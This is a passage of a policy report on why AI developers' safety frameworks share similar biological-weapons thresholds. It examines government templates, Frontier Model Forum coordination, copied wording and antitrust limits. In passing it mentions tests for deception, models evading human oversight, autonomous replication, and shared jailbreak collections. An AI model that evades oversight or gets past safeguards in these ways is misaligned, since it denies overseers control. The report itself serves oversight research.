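| Response to new evidence | Each revises at its own pace, for its own reasons | All who trust the source move in the same direction | Little change until someone revises the template | Developers revise together or wait for one another | The imitator waits for the other developer and then follows |

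Publication dates can rule out an explanation more easily than they can establish one. A developer could not have imitated a framework that had not yet been published, unless it saw a draft. But publishing later is weak evidence of imitation, because every developer except the first published after another developer.

Odd wording is much stronger evidence of a link. Gilardi retells a case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's list of suspected tax havens. The Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, and since Mexico's list had included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. No government would make those mistakes independently, and one that had checked the text would have noticed them. Usually, though, a shared phrase shows only that two documents are connected, not whether one drew on the other or both drew on a third, or whether anyone thought about the phrase before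 reusing it.

A missing citation is weak evidence against imitation, because a company may not want to credit a competitor. Contact between developers is also weak evidence of coordination when they all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, because members talk to each other whether or not they have agreed on any threshold.

The remaining differences between texts are evidence of what spread, if anything did. Gilardi describes Kurt Weyland's distinction between a model, which is one specific design, and a principle, which gives a general direction but leaves the design open. Chile's private pension system was a model that other countries could adopt without major changes, while universal health coverage was a principle that countries put into practice in quite different ways. The non-expert uplift threshold looks more like a principle. OpenAI and Amazon use different baselines, which makes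 it unlikely that one copied the other's full definition, but one may have copied the idea or each may have thought of it independently.

The best test is how developers respond to new evidence, because it lets us observe their decisions as they make them. Two developers that revise their thresholds in the same month may only have read the same study, so it helps to check whether they respond to evidence pointing in either direction. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang on governments that cut public-sector jobs. These governments acted on signs that cuts helped the economy but largely disregarded signs that a bigger public sector did, so they learned only what the prevailing theory had prepared them to learn. A similar imbalance among AI developers would be suggestive but not conclusive, since a cautious company has good reason to react faster to bad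 news than to good.

The table leaves out the number of developers that already have a given threshold because a rising count fits nearly every explanation. Gilardi points out that researchers have used the share or average of earlier adopters to measure norms in one study, learning in another and competition in a third.

Different explanations may account for different parts of the same framework. Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, studied the spread of six environmental policies and expected different mechanisms to matter at different times. A developer might likewise take its list of risk domains from a template, its biological threshold from an expert and its latest revision from a rival. The predictions therefore work best when applied to one feature and one revision at a time.

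### Hard cases

Suppose two companies hire the same biosecurity adviser and end up with the same threshold. If the adviser told both where novices usually fail in the laboratory, and each company set its threshold based on that, the explanation is shared evidence. If the adviser gave both the same draft clause, the explanation is a template. If the adviser mentioned that a competitor already uses the clause, the explanation may be imitation. If the adviser carried proposals back and forth until both companies accepted, the explanation is coordination. An outsider who knows only that the companies shared an adviser cannot tell which explanation is right. Even if it is shared evidence, both thresholds rest partly on one person's understanding of laboratory work.

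A company may also copy a rival's threshold after checking the reasons for it. By the definition used here this is not imitation, even if the wording is identical, because the company relied on its own judgement in keeping the threshold. How much that judgement adds depends on whether the check could have failed. It adds a lot if the company's biologists tested the rival's assumptions and would have changed the threshold had they found it too high, but very little if they were looking for reasons to approve a text that management had already chosen. People who start from someone else's answer tend to stay near it, so even an honest check is probably less independent than a threshold worked out from scratch. A company that checked carefully and one that simply copied could publish identical frameworks. Only records of the check, or a later departure from the rival's threshold, would distinguish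 them.

Round numbers raise a different difficulty, because people can converge without communicating on an answer that clearly stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Simmons and colleagues apply the idea to states, arguing that when several arrangements would work, a powerful government's policy can become the obvious choice for the others.

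Suppose a second developer chose a doubling of scores as the warning sign in its uplift trials, as Anthropic does. If it chose two because it is a simple number, the companies responded separately. If it expected others to use two and wanted comparable results, the case falls just outside the definition of coordination, because the companies did not decide on it together. If it chose two because Anthropic had, it was imitating.

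The match alone does not show which explanation is right, because a match by chance was not very unlikely. Two developers choosing independently among *k* equally attractive numbers will match with probability 1/*k*, which is one in three if the only candidates are twofold, fivefold and tenfold. A shared threshold of 2.3 would be far harder to attribute to chance. Choosing round numbers does not guarantee agreement. The computing thresholds in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are both powers of ten, but one is ten times the other. When developers do choose the same number because it is round, their agreement is no evidence that models become dangerous at that number.

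## Government texts as templates

Templates are the easiest of the five explanations to check, because governments publish theirs. The British government helped produce three: a list of safety practices in October 2023, the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and an overview of safety frameworks in February 2025. Together they explain much of the frameworks' structure, but much less of why eight developers singled out help to non-experts with biological weapons, because none of the three sets the level of a threshold.

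### The British list of October 2023

Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that officials also asked developers about their "Responsible Capability Scaling" policies.

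That phrase is the title of the first of nine groups of practices in the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which officials wrote to accompany the companies' policies. Under responsible capability scaling, a developer would:

- assess a model's risks before developing and deploying it, and keep monitoring them afterwards
- set risk thresholds in advance
- commit in advance to particular safeguards at each threshold, then reassess the risk that remains
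- adapt the safeguards to each stage, from training to public release
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready
- share details of its risk assessments with governments and other AI companies
- make named people accountable and let outsiders verify what it does.

The advice on thresholds was that a developer should tie each one to a dangerous capability and define it by observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. The developer should also consult outsiders, including government, and add lower "buffer" thresholds so that a model does not overshoot the real one. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work much like these buffers, but the precaution is obvious enough that the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

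Developers have largely not followed the advice to write thresholds so that observers would agree on whether they had been crossed. Their biological thresholds still depend on words like "significant" and "meaningful". Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. British officials had partly conceded this point in 2023, when they wrote that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect every risk reliably.

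The list also let developers choose which dangers to cover. It suggested testing models for offensive cyber capabilities, deception, autonomous replication and the ability to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. But it called the people receiving that help "users", without distinguishing a novice from a trained biologist. Its example of a threshold concerned cyberattacks and fraud.

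The UK government called the document a "potential menu" and stressed that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies. It had compiled the menu from what some companies were already doing and what researchers were considering. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy the month before, so "responsible capability scaling" probably resembles that policy because officials drew on it or on METR's earlier proposal.

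### The Seoul clauses

The Seoul commitments turned this menu into a promise. The table goes through the eight clauses, using the text that the UK government published.

| Clause | What signatories undertake to do | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Which risks to assess and which tests to use |
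| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, monitor how close a model is, explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples | Which dangers, at what level, measured how |
| III | Explain how they will identify and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights | Which safeguards each threshold requires |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it | How to judge the risk that remains after safeguards |
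| V | Keep improving their ability to do all this, taking account of best practice and standards | How much to invest, and in what |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Who makes the final decision |
| VII | Publish how they carry out the commitments, and share more with trusted bodies such as their home government | What is too sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess risks and the framework | Whether outsiders take part |

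Clause II comes closest to governing where developers set their thresholds. Signatories should define them "with input from trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Seven of the eight developers with a non-expert uplift threshold are American companies or, like Google DeepMind, belong to one. The American government could therefore have given all seven the same advice, which would explain why their thresholds are similar. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the advice would have been private.

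Under a definition at the end of the text, companies can base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used, or other relevant factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. xAI's limit on how often its models may answer restricted questions is based on a safeguard, so clause II allows this kind of threshold.

The next day, governments issued a statement, which the companies did not sign, that came closer to naming a particular danger. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight.

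This could have steered later developers toward biology, but it is an unlikely source for the non-expert threshold, because a non-state actor such as a terrorist group might include trained microbiologists. The ministers also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all wrote thresholds covering all CBRN weapons.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to develop proposals for common thresholds before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to determine where risks become severe.

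The countries' half of this plan seems to have stalled. France, the next host, shifted the summit toward innovation and investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that presentations on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city rather than at the summit. Six months later, an Oxford study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Developers therefore had no government-agreed level to copy at that point and had to find one elsewhere.

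### The San Francisco conference

Between the two summits, the signatories had a chance to meet and work on their frameworks. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called, held a conference in the San Francisco area on 21 and 22 November 2024 with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described it as a moment for companies to "take stock and share ideas" as they developed their frameworks.

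The organisers' call for submissions, which the institute published as *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, followed the Seoul text clause by clause. It invited signatories to present their current or draft frameworks for feedback. Under clause II it asked how companies define thresholds, how anyone could check that they are adequate, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" The organisers evidently thought Seoul had left these questions open. They also asked what would help companies that had no framework yet.

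The conference was closed to the public. In a first *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the conference was mainly for signatories' employees who were working on the commitments, and secondarily for researchers in related areas such as risk modelling. The department withheld individuals' names as personal data.

A second request produced more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) of 7 October gave a capacity limit of 90, slightly below the "approximately 100" in the call for submissions, and named 44 organisations:

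| Kind of organisation | Named in the October release |
|---|---|
| Public bodies (7) | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, EU AI Office, UK AI Safety Institute, US AI Safety Institute, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Industry bodies, evaluators and technical research groups (12) | Allen Institute for AI, Apollo Research, Centre for AI Safety, Epoch AI, Frontier Model Forum, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, Hugging Face, METR, Pattern Labs, Redwood Research, Scale AI |
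| Universities and academic centres (14) | Alan Turing Institute, Centre for Human-compatible AI, Centre for Information Technology Policy, Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, City University of London, Krueger AI Safety Lab, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Northeastern University, Stanford University, UC Berkeley, University of York, Vector Institute |
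| Policy institutes, charities and funders (11) | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Carnegie Endowment, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Federation of American Scientists, Mozilla, Open Philanthropy, RAND, Tony Blair Institute |

The release describes these organisations as signatories, which must be a mistake, since none of them had signed the commitments. They appear to be the secondary audience of researchers. Both releases predate the conference, so they cannot show who attended or which companies presented drafts.

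The conference is good evidence that developers were in contact, but poor evidence of anything more specific. It ended 80 days before the Paris summit opened, so a company that was still drafting its framework could have picked up ideas there. But it might have taken them from an official, a biosecurity researcher or a rival's draft, and commenting on each other's drafts would not by itself amount to coordination. The conference can't have influenced the first frameworks of Magic and Naver, which had already come out that summer.

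The institute's own overview came too late to be much of a template for the February frameworks. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) submitted *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* on 5 February, five days before the summit. The paper summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought about writing a framework, under the headings of risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Some of its advice may have reached companies earlier, through the conference, but the paper is more likely to have influenced later revisions.

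The institute followed it with a method for applying a framework. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues recommend that developers write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a particular system is safe. A developer could use one to show that a model stays within whatever thresholds it has set. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a frontier system.

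### Meta and Amazon against the clauses

Meta and Amazon had no framework of this kind when they signed the Seoul commitments, and both published one in February 2025. The table compares those first versions, as METR recorded them in March 2025, with the clauses that METR's checklist roughly covers.

| Clause | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessment | Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, but no set timing | Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, with set timing |
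| II. Thresholds | Critical if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic threat scenario, with high and moderate levels below | "Critical Capability Thresholds" for abilities that could severely endanger public safety |
| III. Safeguards | Security for model weights and safeguards on deployed models | Security for model weights and safeguards on deployed models |
| IV. Reaching a threshold | Stop development if the model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development |
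| V. Improvement | A process for updating the framework | A process for updating the framework |
| VI. Governance | Oversight arrangements | Oversight arrangements |

The companies' policies closely match the government text. Meta's promise to stop when it cannot mitigate a critical risk has the same structure as the last sentence of clause IV, and both companies have the two kinds of safeguard that clause III mentions.

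Amazon signed a promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, yet METR found no condition for halting development in its framework. A company following the promise clause by clause would probably have included one, so Amazon seems to have used the text loosely or decided not to go that far. Meta's framework has a smaller gap, and METR's December count includes Meta among the companies with set timing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded nine days after the Paris summit opened that most of the original signatories, including Meta, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

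Clause II leaves companies to define the threshold themselves, and both companies chose one based on uplift to non-experts. The clauses could have prompted them to set thresholds, but they don't mention skill, so they don't explain why both thresholds concern non-experts.

This comparison also somewhat overstates Seoul's influence, because METR drew its checklist from the three earliest frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, opened with the Seoul clauses. A framework that resembled the three earliest ones would therefore score well against the clauses even if its writers had never read them.

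### Developers with thresholds before Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. The UK government acknowledged this when it announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, said companies had committed "to make responsible scaling policies". The post applied Anthropic's term to all such frameworks and pointed to the three that existed.

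Clause IV shows how closely the government text followed developers' practice. OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 restricted deployment and also let the company continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. Five months later, the Seoul signatories promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. The idea was not purely OpenAI's, since the British list of October 2023 had already recommended reassessing the remaining risk after applying safeguards. That list, however, was partly a summary of company practice.

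It is hard to say who had each idea first, because METR, the first few developers and British officials were working on the same problem within a few months of each other. At the Seoul summit, though, governments turned a practice that a few companies already had into an expectation for sixteen.

This makes it hard to tell whether companies that published later followed the government template or imitated their competitors. Even if Amazon had built its framework entirely from the Seoul clauses, it would have reproduced a structure that governments had largely taken from its competitors. The Effective Altruism Forum post expressed doubt that most signatories employed people who evaluate dangerous capabilities. Companies without such staff had the most to gain from a ready-made structure, but the clauses gave them only an outline. More detailed guidance came from the Frontier Model Forum's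 *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which drew on the Seoul clauses, and METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a draft for companies to adapt.

### Signatories without comparable thresholds

The Seoul text does not seem to explain the thresholds themselves, because the companies that signed it did not all end up with similar ones. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when they signed. By December 2025, only five of those thirteen (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had set capability thresholds. Only four had adopted the idea of non-expert uplift, since xAI's biological threshold measures refusals.

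Weak enforcement explains part of this. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for publishing nothing, so the companies without a framework provide little evidence of how the text would have shaped one. Cohere and Naver are better evidence because they published frameworks but set no capability thresholds. They may not have considered this an omission, since clause II allows many kinds of threshold.

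Magic is an exception of the opposite kind. It was not among the original signatories, and the UK government did not add new names to its list until February 2025. Magic had already published its framework, including the non-expert threshold, in summer 2024. It may have agreed to the commitments before the list changed, but it apparently needed neither a place on the list nor the Paris deadline to write a threshold much like those of larger developers.

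The templates therefore explain why many frameworks exist, why they share an outline and why so many were published in February 2025. They don't explain the non-expert threshold. The clauses don't mention it, so they can't account for why some developers chose the same one, and most of the signatories that started from scratch didn't adopt it.

### Thresholds in the EU Code and SB 53

Newer legal texts add requirements for thresholds but still leave companies to decide, for example, how much help to a novice is too much. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes alongside California's SB 53, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based on model capabilities, though companies may add other measures such as risk estimates. The Seoul commitments were less strict and allowed companies to base thresholds on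 safeguards alone. The Code also requires at least one tier above what the model can already do, so a developer whose model reaches its highest tier has to write a higher one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and lets them use several tiers.

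## Coordination through the Frontier Model Forum

Governments left developers to set their own thresholds. If developers coordinated their biological thresholds anywhere, they probably did so through the Frontier Model Forum, which includes six of the largest developers.

### Members and working groups

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's executive director named the same six companies as members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

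To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership* page, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also fund the Forum for at least three years. In practice the Forum has not insisted on a safety framework, since Amazon and Meta joined about nine months before they published theirs.

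Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and supply its whole board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. An earlier version included a promise of a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field, but the current version does not mention one. Most board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) hold policy or public affairs jobs at their companies.

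The Forum held bi-monthly working groups in which members' biosafety staff and outside experts discussed threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. These meetings fed into three briefs on biology, the earliest from December 2024, so the discussions must have begun before then. The Forum publishes the briefs but apparently not what each company argued for.

### From a shared outline to shared risk domains

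In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief proposing five components of a safety framework: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risks and governing the process. The Forum called this a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and offered it as a starting point for companies writing their own frameworks. The Forum drew on the Seoul commitments, expert advice and the frameworks that members had already published.

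Only three members (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had a framework at that point. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft joined a consensus on the structure three months before publishing theirs. This is the clearest case of coordination in the Forum's public record. A company outside the Forum, such as G42, could only have used the same brief as a template.

The brief may help explain why Amazon's framework has no condition for halting development, despite the company's promise at Seoul. The Forum's list of components includes a commitment to pause "development or deployment", which a company could satisfy by pausing deployment alone. Amazon's framework fits the Forum's wording better than it fits the government's, although a single match proves little.

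The Forum also named CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as risks that frameworks should cover, but noted that members had no broad consensus on others, such as increasingly autonomous systems. The February frameworks from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all covered weapons and cyberattacks, but of the three, only Amazon's and Microsoft's treated automated AI research as a danger in its own right. We would expect this pattern if the companies had coordinated, because they should differ on the points they left open. Imitation could also have produced it, since all three could read the earlier frameworks that the Forum had used.

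A second brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. It compares ways of defining a threshold:

- A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.
- A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators can set one because they have data on past failures, which AI developers mostly lack.
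- A capability threshold, the kind that most frameworks use, seemed to the Forum a workable compromise, closer to the danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk.

The Forum added a fourth type, based on the outcomes a model could bring about, and cited a post that Meta, one of its members, had published four days earlier. The Forum was evidently following Meta here. The brief appeared too late to have guided most of the February frameworks, and it set no level for any threshold. Its biological example was a system that gives clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen, but it did not specify how skilled the recipient would be.

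By June 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the emerging consensus on domains had grown to include advanced autonomous behaviour. All six members had published frameworks by then, and the Forum presented the report as a survey of their practices. The standard for consensus was modest, since the Forum noted only that each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains.

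### Whether the Forum produced the biological consensus

The Forum's brief on biological thresholds, dated 12 May 2025, tabulates its members' definitions. All eight developers with a non-expert uplift threshold had already published one by that date.

| Developer | Member of the Forum | Framework | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | No | First version | Summer 2024 |
| Anthropic | Since July 2023 | Version linked in the brief's table | October 2024 |
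| Google DeepMind | Since July 2023 (through Google) | Version 2.0 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Since July 2023 | First version | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Since May 2024 | First version | February 2025 |
| Meta | Since May 2024 | First version | February 2025 |
| G42 | No | First version | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Since July 2023 | Version 2 | April 2025 |

The brief therefore cannot have caused any of these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum itself described the consensus as a pattern in the frameworks that companies had published so far.

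The discussions behind the brief are harder to rule out as an influence. The working group was meeting by the end of 2024, and thresholds were on its agenda. Staff from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have heard there how Anthropic and OpenAI thought about novices, then written something similar. OpenAI could also have used ideas from the group in its April revision.

Forum membership correlates with having a non-expert uplift threshold. Of the twelve frameworks METR counted, six are from members and six are from other developers. All six members have the threshold, but only two of the others (Magic and G42) do. If eight of the twelve developers had adopted it at random, all six members would be among them about 3% of the time (15 of 495 combinations).

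The kind of company that joins the Forum probably explains much of this pattern. The Forum admits only companies that build or deploy the most capable models and have a process for reviewing their safety. These companies have more reason than Cohere or Naver to worry about biological weapons, and more money to hire people who understand them. The calculation also treats the twelve as independent cases, which is wrong if some copied others.

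Magic is the best evidence that a developer could adopt a threshold without the Forum. It published its threshold in the summer of 2024, when it was not a member and the Forum had not yet published guidance on what a framework should contain. The Forum's first brief on the components of frameworks, published that November, cited Magic's policy as an existing example. G42 is weaker evidence, because by February 2025 it could have read several frameworks and the November brief.

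The differences in wording are also evidence against a negotiated threshold. Companies that had agreed on a definition would probably share at least its main phrases, but the members don't even use the same baseline. If they coordinated on biology, they agreed only on the general idea and left each company to write the rest.

In its annual report, the Forum credits itself with a "key role in pioneering" safety frameworks, but in its June 2025 report it traces the practice to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023. The Forum mostly recorded a consensus on the biological threshold that its members had already reached, though its meetings may have helped the three developers that published late to join that consensus.

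Recording the consensus may still influence later frameworks, because a newcomer can now take a ready-made definition from an industry body instead of comparing six frameworks. The Forum is also more cautious about what should follow when a model reaches the threshold. It advises using the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess the model further or add safeguards, and considering it alongside other biological thresholds, because information alone does not give a novice a laboratory or dangerous materials.

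### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange confidential information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with them, and "capabilities of concern". The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The capabilities include those relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

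The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Most are technical, such as improving evaluations or detecting misuse, but one is to inform a company's internal policies and governance frameworks on safety. A member could therefore use a rival's confidential test results when revising a threshold. Outsiders might then see two companies revise their thresholds in the same direction without knowing that both had used the same evidence.

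The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed some uses of the agreement. In February 2026 its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to prompts that could serve either research or an attack, along with datasets for testing the models' responses. It planned to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum.

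None of these examples concerns the level of a threshold. This is only weak evidence that members don't coordinate on levels, because very few details of how they share information are public, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The agreement probably doesn't explain how the thresholds became similar, since seven of the eight non-expert thresholds came before it and OpenAI's revision followed it by only a few weeks. It could plausibly help keep later revisions similar.

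### What competition law allows

American competition law gives rivals a reason to be careful about what they agree on, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their justification. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

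Describing a dangerous ability doesn't restrict anyone, but the promise attached to a threshold may involve withholding a product. If rivals make that promise to each other, a court could see this as an agreement to limit output. Felstead gives the example of a scheme in which developers tell their competitors when a model fails a safety test and all pause together. Such a scheme might be one of the most useful safety measures available, but it resembles the kind of agreement the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

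A developer that promises the public it will pause faces less antitrust risk than one that agrees with a competitor to pause. The Forum's documents are consistent with this distinction, because they describe thresholds and recommend that each company's framework include a commitment to pause, but leave the company to make that commitment itself.

The legal position became less certain in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have since asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to the Department of Justice's *Agencies Launch Joint Public Inquiry for Consideration of Guidance on Collaborations*. An existing law protects some joint research but not agreements that restrict output.

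Uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what Forum members discuss on at least one subject, distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts testimony from Meserole that members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. If lawyers are that wary about a practice that harms all the members, they would presumably be warier about a joint decision on when to stop selling a model.

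But competition law does not explain everything the Forum left vague. Members could probably agree on a test for novice uplift, or on how much uplift counts as "significant", and still decide individually what to do about the result. Felstead includes common safety standards among the forms of collaboration worth protecting. In November 2026 the Forum itself proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum says its biological brief has gaps because the science is young and several questions remain open, which seems at least as important a reason as the law.

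Congress may loosen the restriction. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain severe AI risks or agree to delay a model because of them. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a joint delay and, if challenged in court, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers contributed to the bill, so they have some reason to stress the legal obstacle. The article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

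### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Developers can also end up matching each other without any meeting, because several frameworks tie a company's own precautions to its competitors' behaviour. The Forum's June 2025 report collects examples:

- Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would keep safeguards more conservative than that developer's and argue for regulation.
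- Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

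The same reasoning appears in newer frameworks. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's view that its measures would be effective for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. OpenAI still considers marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible.

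The argument behind these clauses is sensible. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, attackers can use that model, so a second company's safeguards on an equally capable model prevent much less harm. The second company may still lose customers because of those safeguards. Each company therefore has less reason to be strict when another company is not.

This can keep companies' safeguards similar at either a high or a low level of safety. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both have strict safeguards, and a third company releases an equally capable model with almost none. Each clause requires the company to stay stricter than the third company, but not as strict as it was before. If the other conditions were met, both could loosen their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than the third company's. Their safeguards would then be similar because both had responded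 to the same rival, even if they had never spoken to each other.

When a company's baseline is whatever is already available, a rival's release can affect whether the company's own model reaches the threshold. Meta and Microsoft count at least some competitors' models in that baseline. The Forum calls one possible result "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up although no single model crosses a threshold. If each new release raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over what was available before, and developers counted only a doubling as significant, no release would reach the threshold, but eight releases together would more than double the novice's chance (1.1^8 is about 2.14).

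A fixed baseline prevents this drift, though the Forum worries that companies may be unable to keep to one if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. It suggests developers could commit to being at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough about their safeguards for others to check. Matching competitors under such a commitment would be much closer to coordination.

These clauses give developers a reason to keep watching each other's safeguards and to prefer thresholds they can compare. They do not explain why developers chose help to novices as a biological threshold, because they mostly govern what happens after a model reaches a threshold and would work just as well with a threshold for helping experts.

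### The case for and against coordination

The best argument for coordination is that, without it, a company that delays a model for three months to build safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. If both accept the same minimum, neither gains by skipping safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose their common floor for this reason. Any company could still set stricter thresholds, and outsiders could audit the floor.

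One argument against coordination is that a consensus of six companies has to be acceptable to the least willing of them, and a stricter standard would burden all six. Smaller developers, governments and the people at risk have no seat on the Forum's board. Once the companies have published a lenient standard as the industry consensus, any of them can defend its own threshold by pointing to the other five.

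The biological consensus partly supports this worry, since it omits the baselines and quantities that would bind members most. But Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had additional biological thresholds, so not every member settled for the minimum.

Some members now want a body that does more than publish briefs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch one by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the executive order this required did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Their model is FINRA, through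 which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a federal regulator and can fine or expel its members. The three companies have not yet publicly settled what their body could do to a developer that broke its rules.

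## Copied wording and what it shows

If two companies' frameworks contain the same unusual phrase, the documents are probably connected somehow, whereas two companies can meet at the Frontier Model Forum without either influencing the other's threshold. A few frameworks share such phrases, and the clearest examples connect Microsoft's framework to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Most of the eight non-expert uplift thresholds share an idea but very few words.

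### METR's drafts for developers

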